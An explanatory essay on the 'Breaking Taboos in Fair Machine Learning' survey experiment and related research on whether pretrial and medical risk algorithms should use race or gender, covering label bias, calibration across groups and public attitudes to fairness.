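# "Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning": the experiment by Nyarko, Goel and Sommers on race and gender in algorithms

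## Why removing race or gender from an algorithm can hurt the people it is meant to protect

*Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, by Julian Nyarko, Sharad Goel and Roseanna Sommers, is a survey experiment on why Americans object to algorithms that use a person's race or gender. People might think it is wrong in itself to sort defendants this way, or they might expect it to harm Black people and women. Nyarko is at Stanford Law School, Goel was then at Stanford and later moved to the Harvard Kennedy School, and Sommers was at the University of Michigan. They surveyed the general public, computer scientists and lawyers between July and September 2020, and published the paper in 2021 at EAAMO, a conference on equity and access in algorithms. Their main finding was that support for using race and gender rose considerably after people read a short argument that leaving them out can hurt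 Black people and women. The argument is counterintuitive and holds only under certain statistical conditions.

The algorithms in the experiment are pretrial risk assessments, scores that estimate the risk a defendant poses if released before trial. Developers build them by fitting a model to the records of past defendants. The model uses things like age and criminal history to predict whether the police will arrest someone again. A judge can consult the score when deciding whether to release a defendant. Race and gender are protected characteristics, meaning that the law restricts treating people differently because of them. A group-specific tool uses the person's race (or gender) as an input, while a blind tool does not.

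Lawyers have argued for decades about what discrimination is. On the anticlassification view, it means sorting people by a protected characteristic, whatever the result. On the antisubordination view, it means worsening the position of a disadvantaged group, so a rule can be discriminatory without mentioning race, or acceptable even if it does. The two views often condemn the same things, such as school segregation. Nyarko and colleagues illustrate the difference with *Gratz v. Bollinger*, a 2003 Supreme Court case in which, as they describe it, a public university automatically gave 20 out of 100 points to applicants from underrepresented minorities. This is discrimination under anticlassification because the university sorts applicants by race, but not necessarily under antisubordination, because the points help a disadvantaged group.

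Nyarko and colleagues thought that most people in the debate over algorithms had taken anticlassification for granted and were arguing about whether deleting race was enough or developers should also delete proxies, such as home zip code.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018), a review of the field, puts the anticlassification rule in mathematical form. It splits everything the court can observe about a person, *x*, into a protected part *x*ₚ and an unprotected part *x*ᵤ. The decision *d* must satisfy *d*(*x*) = *d*(*x*′) for any two people with the same *x*ᵤ, so two defendants who are alike in everything but race get the same decision. This can hurt people when those with the same *x*ᵤ are not equally risky.

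### Women and men with the same record

Decisions based on a risk score usually use a cutoff, which Corbett-Davies and Goel derive from costs and benefits. If detaining someone costs society *c* and preventing a crime is worth *b*, then detaining a defendant who has probability *r* of committing a crime when released has an expected benefit of *r* × *b*. Detention is therefore worth the cost when *r* is at least *c*/*b*. If preventing a crime is worth twice what a detention costs, the cutoff is 50%. The calculation assumes that *r* is accurate for the individual defendant.

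A blind tool can't give each group its own *r*. At best it estimates the average over everyone with the same record, weighted by each group's share of those people:

*r*(blind) = share of women × *r*(women) + share of men × *r*(men)

When the groups differ, that average is too high for the one with the lower risk and too low for the other.

Gender is the best documented case. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarises a 2016 study by Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp, who followed 14,310 federal offenders scored with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), a tool that omits gender. The PCRA predicted arrest well for both sexes, but among people it rated "moderate" risk, 37% of the women and 52% of the men reoffended. At the same score, men were 1.53 times more likely than women to be arrested for any crime and 2.27 times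 more likely to be arrested for a violent one.

If men made up 85% of the moderate band (an invented share), the blind estimate for men and women together would be 0.85 × 52% + 0.15 × 37%, or about 50%. That is two points too low for the men and thirteen points too high for the women, whose error is larger because they are the smaller group.

The women in the study had slightly lower scores on average, entirely because the men had longer or more serious criminal histories. So a gender-blind tool reflects some of the difference between the sexes, but not the part that remains between a man and a woman with the same history.

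Federal officers use the PCRA after conviction, not before trial, mostly to decide who should get intensive services. But Corbett-Davies and Goel found the same pattern in COMPAS, a widely known commercial risk score, using data from Broward County, Florida. Women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. A woman with a seven was about as risky as a man with a five, and the two-point gap held across the whole range of scores. A judge who detained everyone with a seven, on the grounds that such people usually reoffend, would be detaining women who mostly would not.

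Correcting the error raises men's risk estimates. Corbett-Davies and Goel answer that a court that used gender could detain fewer people, especially women, and keep the public just as safe, because it would no longer hold women while releasing more dangerous men. The arithmetic seems right, but it won't console a man who is detained because of how other men behave. Even so, Wisconsin was already using gender-specific tools in 2018, and Corbett-Davies and Goel mention anecdotal reports of judges elsewhere who mentally discount women's scores.

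### What an arrest record is evidence of

For race, the argument is that the same input can mean different things for different groups. Suppose the police in a city arrest Black men for minor violations but let white men go for the same conduct. Three prior arrests are then weak evidence that a Black defendant is dangerous, because many harmless Black men have them, but much stronger evidence that a white defendant is. A race-blind tool has to treat the two records as equivalent, so it overstates the Black man's risk and understates the white man's.

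In an example from Corbett-Davies and Goel, a Black man and a white man have sold drugs equally often and are equally likely to offend again. But the tool uses data on arrests, not sales, and the Black man has probably been arrested more often, so it gives him a higher score. A model that also uses race can give past drug arrests less weight when the defendant is Black. Nyarko and colleagues see the same possibility in car insurance. If traffic police ticket Black and Hispanic drivers more readily, a pricing formula that counts speeding tickets will overestimate how likely those drivers are to crash.

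There is less evidence of this harm in actual risk tools for race than for gender. Nyarko and colleagues say only that leaving out race may overstate Black defendants' risk in specific circumstances. But in an earlier study of more than 34,000 offenders, which Palo Alto University also describes, Skeem and Lowenkamp found that a given score on the PCRA, a risk tool, meant roughly the same probability of rearrest for Black and white offenders, so interpreting its scores separately by race would have changed little.

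I̶t is tempting to stop there, but rearrest is also something that the police do.

If officers arrest Black people too readily before the score is calculated, they probably continue to do so afterwards, and equal rearrest rates would then hide a lower rate of actual crime among them. Corbett-Davies and Goel think this problem is serious for drug offences but smaller for violent offences, where the racial make-up of the people arrested is in line with what victims report.

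### A worked example from medicine

Researchers can test the argument on diabetes, an outcome they can measure properly. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023), which Goel and Nyarko co-wrote, uses data on 18,000 American adults from a national health survey. Early diagnosis helps patients, but screening takes money and time, so it makes sense only for people whose risk is high enough. The paper sets the cutoff at 1.5%, based on earlier medical research. It compares a blind model, which estimates risk from factors such as age and body mass index (BMI), with a model that also includes race and ethnicity.

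The race-blind model estimates a diabetes risk of about 1.15% for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5, which is below the cutoff for screening. But the actual rate among Asian patients with that score is close to 2%, so this patient should be screened. For a 40-year-old White patient with a BMI of 20.5, the model estimates a risk of 1.9%, which is high enough for screening, although only 1.3% of such patients have diabetes. The group-specific model gets both decisions right.

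Across the whole sample, the blind model would leave out nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit from screening. It would also send about 9% of White patients for a test whose expected drawbacks outweigh its benefits for them. The model would underestimate risk for Black and Hispanic patients, as it does for Asian patients.

Blinding hurts both groups in this example, which makes it an easier case than bail. Patients benefit from an accurate score whether it moves up or down, but defendants benefit from a low score whether or not it is accurate, so greater accuracy in court helps some defendants and hurts others.

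Chohlas-Wood and colleagues object to people imposing blinding without considering the harm it does, but even in the medical case they don't claim that the numbers alone are enough to decide whether to use race. Someone might hold that it is inherently wrong to make decisions about people based on a group they can't leave. Or they might worry that race-based medicine encourages the belief that races differ by nature, and that this would harm marginalised patients more than a missed test, since many of them already distrust the health system.

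### When an extra input makes the score worse

The diabetes result depends heavily on a blood test that the survey gave its participants, which let the researchers identify people who had the disease without knowing it. When they trained a model on doctors' diagnoses alone, it underestimated risk for everyone, and most for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though race was one of its inputs. A likely reason is that people with less access to doctors get fewer diagnoses.

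Statisticians call this label bias, meaning that the outcome in the data is a skewed record of the outcome that matters. Criminal risk tools have the same problem, because they predict arrest while courts care about crime. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that an extra input can make predictions worse when labels are biased. They show that developers should leave an input out if, with the other inputs held fixed, its correlations with the recorded outcome and the true outcome have opposite signs.

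In symbols, let *Y* be the true outcome (crime), *Y*′ the recorded one (arrest), *X* the inputs already in the model and *Z* the candidate input. For a model that is linear in *Z*, the condition is

sign Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*) = −sign Cov(*Y*′, *Z* | *X*)

The proof is short. Write *Ŷ* for the prediction that uses both *X* and *Z*. Adding *Z* changes the average squared error, measured against the true outcome, by

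E[Var(*Ŷ* | *X*)] − 2 E[Cov(*Ŷ*, *Y* | *X*)]

The first term is the extra spread that *Z* creates among people who otherwise look the same, and it can only add error. The second term reduces error if that spread goes in the direction of the truth. When the signs are opposite, the spread goes in the wrong direction, so nothing offsets the first term and the error grows. If the record differs from the truth only by random noise, the second term always removes at least as much error as the first adds, and the usual advice to use all the data holds.

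"Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning" uses neighbourhood as its main example. Suppose two people have identical arrest records, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. It takes fewer offences to build up the same record there, so this person has probably offended less and will probably offend less in future, but is more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests and given the neighbourhood will therefore raise their risk score when it ought to lower it. This reasoning requires that neighbourhood itself has little effect on how much crime people commit. If the effect is large, there is good reason to include neighbourhood in the model.

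Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county. Nobody knows which of those people really went on to offend, so the researchers simulated offending under a range of assumptions. The model without location did better when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record, but the model with location did better when they assumed a strong enough link in the opposite direction. A developer can't determine from the arrest data which assumption is true.

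The case for a race-specific tool is less secure than the case for one that uses neighbourhood. It assumes that police arrest Black people too readily. If that is true of future arrests as well as past ones, a tool trained on rearrest could use race to raise Black defendants' scores instead of lowering them as promised. Corbett-Davies and Goel noted in 2018 that adding race corrects for a skewed arrest history only if the developer measures the outcome accurately. The argument about three prior arrests is therefore sound only for a tool trained on something better than ordinary arrest data, or at least on a type of arrest that closely tracks crime.

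A second example, from healthcare, concerns race more directly. Some health systems offer extra care to patients with complex needs, whom they choose using algorithms that predict future medical spending. White patients tend to spend more than equally sick Black patients because they have better access to care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared a model that used 150 inputs with one that used only 128 measures of current health, leaving out past spending and all demographic information, including race. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model identified more of the patients who turned out to have at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients. Because the smaller model left out both race and past spending, the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from removing race.

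Nyarko and Goel worked with Chohlas-Wood and others to build an algorithm that masks race when prosecutors decide whether to charge someone, so they do not oppose all blinding.

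## How the experiment was run and what people chose

The experiment tested whether the argument about arrest records, and a similar one about women, would change people's minds. Nyarko and colleagues ran it on 1,009 American adults in July 2020, on 209 computer scientists that August and on 249 practising lawyers in September. They chose the two professions because computer scientists design algorithms and lawyers regulate them. They preregistered all three surveys, meaning they filed their plans before collecting the data.

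The adults came from Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online studies, and each got $3 for about ten minutes. Nyarko and colleagues call this sample representative of the US population, but only for sex, age and ethnicity. Prolific warns that its representative samples include only Prolific users, so they can't fully represent people who never take online surveys. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compares one of these samples with another that also matched the census on education, income and region. Researchers gave both groups the same survey about AI in late 2024. The Prolific group was more liberal, and 51% of it had a university degree, compared with 39% of the other group.

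This matters more for the starting point, the share of Americans who prefer a blind tool before hearing any argument, than for the experiment's main comparison, because random assignment puts similar groups of people in every condition.

The computer scientists also came from Prolific. The researchers collected 242 responses and dropped 33 from people who didn't confirm that they had a computer science degree or were working on one. The remaining 209 may therefore include students. Another survey company, Centiment, recruited the lawyers.

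### What the participants read

All participants began with a short explanation of pretrial detention and of the proposal to use risk scores in release decisions. Half then considered whether the risk-scoring tool should use race, and the other half whether it should use gender. The researchers also randomly varied how much participants learned about the effects of using that information.

The 126 people in the control condition learned nothing more. In the general context condition, 120 people read a short summary of an expert argument, and in the specific context condition, 613 people saw how many defendants each tool would release. These groups total 859 people, 150 fewer than the full sample. Nyarko and colleagues also describe a version of the specific context that used real data from Broward County, Florida. They don't give its size, but the missing 150 people may have seen it.

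The general context passage on race drew on the work of the legal scholar Sandra Mayson. Participants read the argument about three prior arrests, in which unequal policing leads a race-blind tool to misjudge both Black and white men. They then read that this is discrimination on the basis of race, and that some experts therefore want risk assessments to include race.

The gender passage had the same structure but gave a different reason for the error. Participants read that women are much less likely than men to be involved in violent crime, that the same is true of defendants after release, and that a gender-blind tool ignores this difference. Unlike the race passage, which attributed the error to unequal policing, it didn't present the error as anyone's fault. If one passage persuades more people, the wording could be the cause as much as whether the passage is about race or gender.

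Neither passage contained numbers or counterarguments, so the experiment measures how people respond to one side of the case. The researchers wanted to imitate what people hear when experts are cited in public debate, and one-sided summaries are realistic enough for that. But participants did not learn, for instance, that a tool trained on rearrests might use race to raise Black defendants' scores.

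In the specific context condition, participants saw a picture of 100 Black and 100 white defendants (or 100 women and 100 men) under each tool, with the number whom the tool would release. The blind tool always released 50 from each group. The group-specific tool followed one of five scenarios, each equally likely:

| Black (or female) defendants released | White (or male) defendants released | Change for Black (or female) defendants, compared with the blind tool |
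|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 20 fewer |
| 45 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 5 fewer |
| 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | none |
| 55 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 5 more |
| 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 20 more |

The researchers then asked a question to check whether participants understood which tool released more Black (or female) defendants. They also asked participants to assume that the results would hold in their own state.

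All participants then said whether they strongly or slightly preferred one of the two tools, or answered "other". Nyarko and colleagues scored the four preferences as −3 (strongly prefer the blind tool), −1 (slightly prefer the blind tool), 1 (slightly prefer the group-specific tool) and 3 (strongly prefer the group-specific tool).

### What people chose without an argument

In the control condition, 90% of participants preferred the race-blind tool and 10% the race-specific one. Most were firm about it, with 76% strongly preferring the blind tool and the other 14% slightly preferring it. The average score depends on how strongly the remaining 10% felt. If all of them only slightly preferred the race-specific tool, it is

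0.76 × (−3) + 0.14 × (−1) + 0.10 × 1 = −2.32

and if all of them strongly preferred it, the last term becomes 0.10 × 3 and the average is −2.12. So the baseline for race lies between about −2.3 and −2.1, close to the bottom of the scale.

Participants were much less opposed to using gender, partly because some already believed that women are less likely to reoffend. Here 65% preferred the blind tool and 35% preferred the gender-specific one.

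Nyarko and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 100 online workers, by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, that found something similar. Only 21% of those workers thought it fair for a pretrial tool to use race, and 26% thought it fair to use gender. When the researchers asked them to suppose that the information made predictions more accurate, the figures rose to 42% and 55%. The same people answered both questions, so some may have changed their answers because they sensed that the researchers expected them to. Nyarko and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing answers from different people.

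### What the argument changed

Among people who had read the passage on race, the average score was close to 0, a rise of a little over two points. That is roughly as if each person had moved up one answer, for example from strongly preferring the blind tool to slightly preferring it. This seems to me a big shift for one short passage. A difference this large would turn up less than once in a thousand tries if the passage had no effect (*p* < 0.001).

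The passage on gender also brought the average close to 0, but the average had started nearer the middle, and the evidence for this effect is much weaker. The *p*-value was 0.048, just under the conventional limit of 0.05, so the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from barely above zero to about twice the survey's estimate.

Nyarko and colleagues describe people in the general context condition as "largely ambivalent". This fairly describes the average, but it doesn't mean that a majority supported the race-specific tool. An average of exactly 0 could come from 75% of people slightly preferring the race-specific tool and 25% strongly preferring the blind one, or from 25% strongly preferring the race-specific tool and 75% slightly preferring the blind one. It could also come from half the participants feeling strongly each way, in which case hardly anyone would be ambivalent. Even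 in the least favourable of these cases, support for the race-specific tool rose from 10% to about 25%.

The researchers add that they could no longer reject the hypothesis that people had, on average, no preference for the blind tools. With about 60 people answering each question, this is weak evidence that the preference had disappeared. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a plausible assumption for this scale, the margin of error on the average is about half a point in either direction, so the experiment could easily have missed a small remaining preference for blinding.

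### Computer scientists and lawyers

The professional samples were too small for the full design, so computer scientists and lawyers saw only the control and general context conditions, again divided between race and gender. Their preferences were similar to the public's in both conditions, and the argument shifted them by a similar amount. Nyarko and colleagues found the lawyers' responses surprising, since lawyers have been among the most vocal defenders of the idea that blinding is ethically necessary.

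It would have been hard for the surveys to find a difference, however. Dividing 209 computer scientists into four cells leaves about 52 in each, and 249 lawyers make cells of about 62. That is enough to detect a shift as big as the public's on race, but comparing the shifts of two groups is a much harder task. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, gives the formulas. In a balanced experiment on *N* people whose scores have standard deviation σ, the standard errors are

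overall effect: 2σ/√*N*

difference between two groups' effects: 4σ/√*N*

The error doubles because the difference combines four averages, each from a quarter of the people, while the overall effect combines two averages, each from half of them. Gelman gets to 16 by also assuming that the difference is half the size of the overall effect. The ratio of signal to noise is then a quarter as large, so making up for it takes 4², or 16, times as many people.

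About 250 people, counting both lawyers and members of the public, answered the question on race in the two conditions the groups shared. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' shifts is 4 × 2/√250, or about 0.5 points. A difference must be 2.8 standard errors, or 1.4 points, to have an 80% chance of being detected. The public moved by a little over 2 points, so the argument could have been less than half as effective on lawyers and the surveys would still have had a one in five chance of missing the difference.

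This weakness is common. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examines 159 studies from influential psychology journals and estimates their median chance of detecting a difference of this kind, at its typical size, at 18%. The professional samples are good evidence that the argument can sway experts too, but they don't show whether experts and the public respond equally.

### Numbers instead of an argument

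In the specific context condition, support for the group-specific tool rose with the share of Black or female defendants it released, as one would expect if people care about results. But in all five scenarios, support for the race-specific tool was lower than in the general context condition, where participants read a passage with no figures. This was true even when the tool would release 70 Black defendants out of 100 instead of 50.

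Nyarko and colleagues say they don't know why, but they conjecture that people found the examples in the passage more relatable. They point out that some participants in the general context condition referred to those examples when explaining their choice.

The design of the scenarios offers another explanation. The blind tool released half of each group, which already looks fair, and any gain for Black defendants came with an equal loss for white defendants. In the 70/30 scenario, the alternative tool used race and released Black defendants more than twice as often as white defendants. Participants saw no figures suggesting that the blind tool had made a mistake. Both tools also always released 100 of the 200 defendants, so the scenarios ruled out the benefit that Corbett-Davies and Goel claim for group-specific tools, which is that a court could detain fewer people in total.

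Other research suggests that equal rates appeal to people. *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019) describes an experiment that matched each participant's choices to the mathematical definition of fairness that fit them best. In a crime prediction scenario, the best fit for 80% of participants was demographic parity, the rule that a tool should give each group favourable decisions at the same rate.

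A more recent experiment comes closer to the 70/30 scenario. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, asked 595 Americans about an algorithm that advises courts on bail. Some read that it was equally likely to recommend release whatever a defendant's demographic group. Others read that, among defendants with similar charges and records, it favoured either groups that had suffered discrimination in the past or groups that had enjoyed an advantage. People rated the equal algorithm well above the other two, which on average they rated about equally low. Participants who were not white rated the algorithm that favoured disadvantaged groups higher than white participants did.

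Lima and colleagues also told some participants, before they read about the algorithm, that bail decisions had long been unfair to marginalised groups. This had no detectable effect on their ratings. The passage that was so effective in Nyarko and colleagues' experiment also described an injustice, but it went on to explain how that injustice makes a blind tool misjudge people. That explanation may have persuaded participants, although the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

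An earlier result from Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) fits less well. In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness*, 502 online workers compared two models for granting bail. In some comparisons, as Nyarko and colleagues summarise them, only the model that used race gave both racial groups the same chance of bail, yet people still tended to prefer the model that was blind to race. So equal release rates are not enough to win people over to a tool that uses race. But when a blind tool produces equal rates, people may be less likely to choose an alternative, since the blind tool then looks fair in its results as well as its method.

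A better test would reverse the starting point, so that the blind tool releases, say, 40 Black and 60 white defendants and the race-specific tool releases 50 of each. None of the five scenarios tested this case, although it is closer to the harm that the general context passage describes.

The scenarios also left out public safety. Nyarko and colleagues considered including it, but a tool's performance can be measured in many ways, and they thought that showing a few measures would confuse people and showing all of them would overwhelm them. They relied instead on what participants already believed, and they report that none of the participants' written explanations implied a need for more information. This is weak evidence that the omission didn't matter, because people who make assumptions about missing information rarely say so.

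Someone who saw 20 more Black defendants released could have assumed either that the blind tool had overestimated their risk or that the race-specific tool was letting dangerous people go. Readers of the general context passage had less reason to wonder which was true, because they had read that the blind tool was the inaccurate one.

Participants might also have discounted the numbers because they came from a hypothetical study. To check, the researchers told half of the people who saw the Broward County data that the study was real and the other half that it was hypothetical. Those told it was real still slightly preferred the blind tool, with an average score of −1, compared with −0.86 among the rest. The difference was not statistically significant. If about 150 people took part, the margin of error would be roughly 0.6 points, which would rule out a large effect but not a modest one.

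## Whether people object on principle or because of results

Nyarko and colleagues conclude that a large share of the public sees blinding as a way to get fair outcomes, not as a moral requirement. They distinguish deontological reasons for keeping race out of an algorithm (using race is wrong in itself) from consequentialist ones (using race would have bad results, such as more Black people in jail). Learning that a blind tool harms Black defendants should change the minds of people with consequentialist reasons, but not those with deontological ones. Many people did change their answers after reading the passage on race, so the researchers infer that many had been thinking about results all along.

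The shift is good evidence that most people don't hold an absolute rule against using race, because two paragraphs would not have moved them if they did. But a principle need not be absolute. Most people think lying is wrong and would still lie to protect a friend from an attacker. Similarly, someone might think that sorting defendants by race is wrong but that jailing harmless people by mistake is worse. The passage could change this person's answer even though their original objection had nothing to do with results. Nyarko and colleagues needed more direct evidence to show people's motives.

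### What people assumed the race-specific tool would do

If people oppose a race-specific tool because they expect it to hurt Black defendants, telling them it will should not change their answers. Nyarko and colleagues compared roughly 60 people who were given no information with roughly 120 who read that the race-specific tool would release fewer Black defendants than the race-blind tool. The two groups gave almost identical answers.

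Their theory predicts this, but so does an absolute rule against using race, since people who follow such a rule would ignore the release figures. Answers also had little room to become more negative, because most of the uninformed group had already chosen the most negative answer. The rise in support when the figures favoured Black defendants is more informative, because an absolute rule can't explain it. It shows that results matter to some people, but it doesn't show what they had assumed beforehand.

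The results for gender support the researchers' interpretation a little more. Uninformed people answered somewhat differently from those who read that the gender-specific tool would release fewer women. Some of the uninformed group had apparently expected it to release more women, since 55% of those who preferred that tool wrote that women are less likely to commit crimes. So people were more open to using a protected characteristic when they expected it to help the disadvantaged group, although they may also find sorting by gender less offensive than sorting by race. The simplest check would have been to ask people how many Black defendants they thought each tool would release, but Nyarko and colleagues don't report asking this.

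### The choice between two reasons

After stating their preference and explaining it in their own words, participants read two arguments for blinding and chose the one closer to their view. The principled argument was that it is wrong to categorise people by race, because the decision about a Black defendant would then depend on what other Black defendants had done. The argument about results was that using race could put more Black defendants in jail, and that removing it is the best way to protect them. Among participants who had no information, 25% chose the argument about results, compared with 32% of everyone else.

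Nyarko and colleagues call the people who chose the argument about outcomes "closet consequentialists", because hardly anyone mentioned outcomes until they had to choose between that argument and the one about principle. The passage affected this group more than it affected the people who chose principle, and the researchers think the group accounts for much of the overall shift.

It can't account for all of it. The two groups gave similar answers when they had no information, so the overall shift is roughly

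share(outcome) × shift(outcome) + share(principle) × shift(principle)

Suppose a third of the readers were closet consequentialists and the passage moved each of them by three points, half the scale. They would account for one point of the average shift. The average shift on race was a little over two points, so the other two thirds must have moved by more than one and a half points on average. On these assumptions, more than half of the change came from people who said they objected on principle. Nyarko and colleagues do report that these people also became more receptive.

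Another problem is that participants picked their reason after reading the passage, which may have influenced their choice. In an invented example, 24 of 100 readers would normally choose the outcome-based argument and 76 the principle. The passage persuades half of each group, 12 and 38 people, so it is equally effective for both. But 8 of the 38 then choose the outcome-based argument because it seems to fit what they have just read. That group now has 32 members, of whom 20, or 63%, are persuaded, compared with 30 of the remaining 68, or 44%. The passage appears to work better on consequentialists only because some of the people it persuaded have moved into that group.

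Nyarko and colleagues considered whether the information had primed people to think about outcomes. They reply that the shares with and without information, 32% and 25%, are similar. The difference is not statistically significant, but only 126 people received no information, so the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about −1 to +15 percentage points, which means priming may have had no effect or may have changed the answers of as many as one person in seven.

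The choice could also have led some consequentialists to pick the argument from principle. Both arguments begin by rejecting the use of race, so people whom the passage had convinced had to pick a reason for a view they no longer held. The outcome-based argument also warned that using race could put more Black defendants in jail, the opposite of what they had just read, so some of them may have chosen the principle instead.

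### What people wrote

In their own words, people given no information mostly objected in moral terms. One called the use of race to decide whether someone is dangerous "morally wrong", and another thought there was already too much bias against minorities. Among those who preferred the race-specific tool after reading the passage, many wrote that it would make better predictions. Only two clearly said they preferred it because it would release more Black defendants.

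Nyarko and colleagues suggest that people avoid giving consequentialist reasons, and they cite research showing that others regard such reasons as less moral. That may be part of the explanation, but these participants took part online and had little reason to impress anyone. They may have meant it when they wrote that they wanted a tool that estimates risk accurately.

People may want accuracy for its results, on principle, or both. An accurate tool can let a court detain fewer harmless people. It also gives each defendant a score that matches their own risk, which is close to the principle of treating people as individuals. Someone who wants accuracy for either reason doesn't have to care about the position of Black people as a group, which is the concern of the antisubordination view.

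Other studies also suggest that accuracy matters. In the survey of 100 online workers from *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (2016), the follow-up question mentioned better predictions but no benefit to any group. This doubled the share who thought it fair to use race, although they were still a minority.

Estornell, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*, asked 114 people to choose an algorithm for hiring workers to label pictures of dogs. The more accurate algorithms used facts that workers can't control, such as eyesight and age, and the most accurate one also used their parents' jobs and income. Participants overwhelmingly recommended the most accurate algorithm and generally judged it fairer. In a pilot survey of 50 people, respondents considered a fact fair to use if it seemed relevant to the job, whether or not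 workers could control it. But the researchers left race and gender out of the main experiment to avoid legal complications, and people may object more to algorithms that use those.

A study can separate accuracy from concern for a disadvantaged group only by using a case where the two conflict. Pierson (2017), in *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness*, described a program that recommends courses to students. Using gender would make its recommendations more accurate but make women less likely to see science classes. In an online survey of 573 people, men gave the use of gender an average of 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, and women gave it 2.5. So most people did not think accuracy justified the harm to women. But Pierson didn't ask about a version in which using gender would help women, and some participants may have objected to using gender at all.

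Pierson also asked the same question of 87 students in two computer science classes, before and after an hour's lecture and discussion. The average answer rose from 2.1 to 2.5 among men and from 1.4 to 1.6 among women, even though the question still said that women would lose out. The increase surprised Pierson, who had given the lecture. The students may have changed their answers because they learned that gender can often be inferred from other data when it is left out. If so, people can become less attached to blinding without hearing that the alternative helps anyone disadvantaged. But the change was small, and Pierson had no comparison class that answered twice without a lecture.

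### Which part of the passage changed people's minds

The passage that Nyarko and colleagues used made claims about accuracy and racial inequality, and attributed both to experts. Any of these elements, or the lack of a counterargument, could have changed people's minds, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

The passage ended its description of the blind tool's errors with a sentence that is especially problematic for the researchers' inference: "It discriminates on the basis of race." A person with a firm principle against racial discrimination could read this, decide that the blind tool broke the principle, and switch to the race-specific tool without giving any weight to results.

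A follow-up experiment could show some people only the passage's claim about accuracy and others only its claim about inequality. It could also add an opposing expert. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, or a direct replication of the original. Nyarko and colleagues measured each person's opinion only once, minutes after the passage, so the change may not have lasted.

The bail experiment by Harrison and colleagues gives a hint about which claim matters. Participants generally preferred the blind model to one that equalised the chance of bail, but Nyarko and colleagues note that opinion was split when the second model used race to equalise false positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of people rated dangerous among those who would not reoffend. People were apparently more willing to accept the use of race to equalise these errors than to equalise the chance of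 bail.

### Correcting an error or doing a favour

This distinction may explain why participants in the bail experiment by Lima and colleagues disliked an algorithm that favoured marginalised groups. A race-specific tool that gives less weight to Black defendants' arrests could make the same recommendations as that algorithm.

But participants in the two experiments had read different explanations. In the passage from Nyarko and colleagues, the two defendants have the same record but are not equally dangerous, so treating them alike is a mistake. Lima and colleagues wrote only that the algorithm prioritised certain groups. Their participants may well have pictured two equally dangerous defendants, with one of them getting a favour. Someone could consistently want a court to correct its errors and object to it doing favours.

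Kuhn and Osaki (2023) also found evidence that reasons matter. In *When is Discrimination Unfair?*, they asked 642 online workers to judge employers who had rejected an applicant because of race. The applicants were equally qualified and the outcome was always the same, but the employer's reason varied. Some employers had relied on a neighbour's complaints about workers of that race, and others on reliable statistics from a large network of businesses. Others disliked dealing with people of that race or feared losing customers who did. On a fairness scale from −3 to 3, people rated decisions made for the less justifiable reasons about 0.9 points lower. They rated decisions based on good statistics as slightly fair on average.

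People who cared only about results would have rated all these decisions alike. The finding also points to a risk in hoping that accuracy will make race-specific tools acceptable. Half of these scenarios were about Black applicants, and if good statistics can justify using race to help a Black defendant, some people will think they also justify using it to reject a Black applicant.

Liberals and moderates objected more when the rejected applicant was Black, but they also wanted to judge employers by the same rules regardless of the applicant's race. Kuhn and Osaki estimate that these participants gave the two considerations about equal weight when they conflicted. If many people combine a principle with a concern for results in this way, we learn little about how they think by asking them to choose between the two.

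A smaller study suggests that people also care about why groups differ. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 85 people, recruited mainly through a university and data science groups, about a system that detects cancer in patients of two races. Participants preferred a system with equal accuracy for both races when they read that separate models for each race worked equally well, or had no information about how well those models worked. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants often thought it fairer to keep the difference, but they were less accepting of it if they blamed biased or unbalanced data.

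### Who disagrees with whom

Lima and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 598 people, on an algorithm that recommends job applicants for interview. On average, people rated an algorithm that favoured marginalised applicants below one that treated everyone equally, but above one that favoured historically privileged applicants. Liberals rated the algorithm that favoured marginalised applicants about as highly as the one that treated everyone equally, while conservatives rated it about as low as the one that favoured privileged applicants.

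In the bail experiment, ratings differed clearly by race. Participants who were not white rated the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups as highly as the equal one, while white participants rated it as low as the one that favoured privileged groups. Liberals again seemed more positive than conservatives, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants' gender made no detectable difference in either experiment.

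Lima and colleagues suggest that because applicants compete for the same job, some people think it makes sense to give priority to those whom employers have treated badly. Defendants don't compete for bail, and people may think that reoffending is up to the individual. The researchers also think that race comes to mind more readily in debates about criminal justice than in those about hiring, where gender and sexual orientation are prominent too.

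Their other explanation is that people disagree about who is marginalised. Asked which groups came to mind, 82% of participants named racial minorities. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to name several of the groups, and in the bail experiment white participants were less likely to name racial minorities. But participants answered this question after judging the algorithm, so people who had just rejected it may have been reluctant to name the groups it would help.

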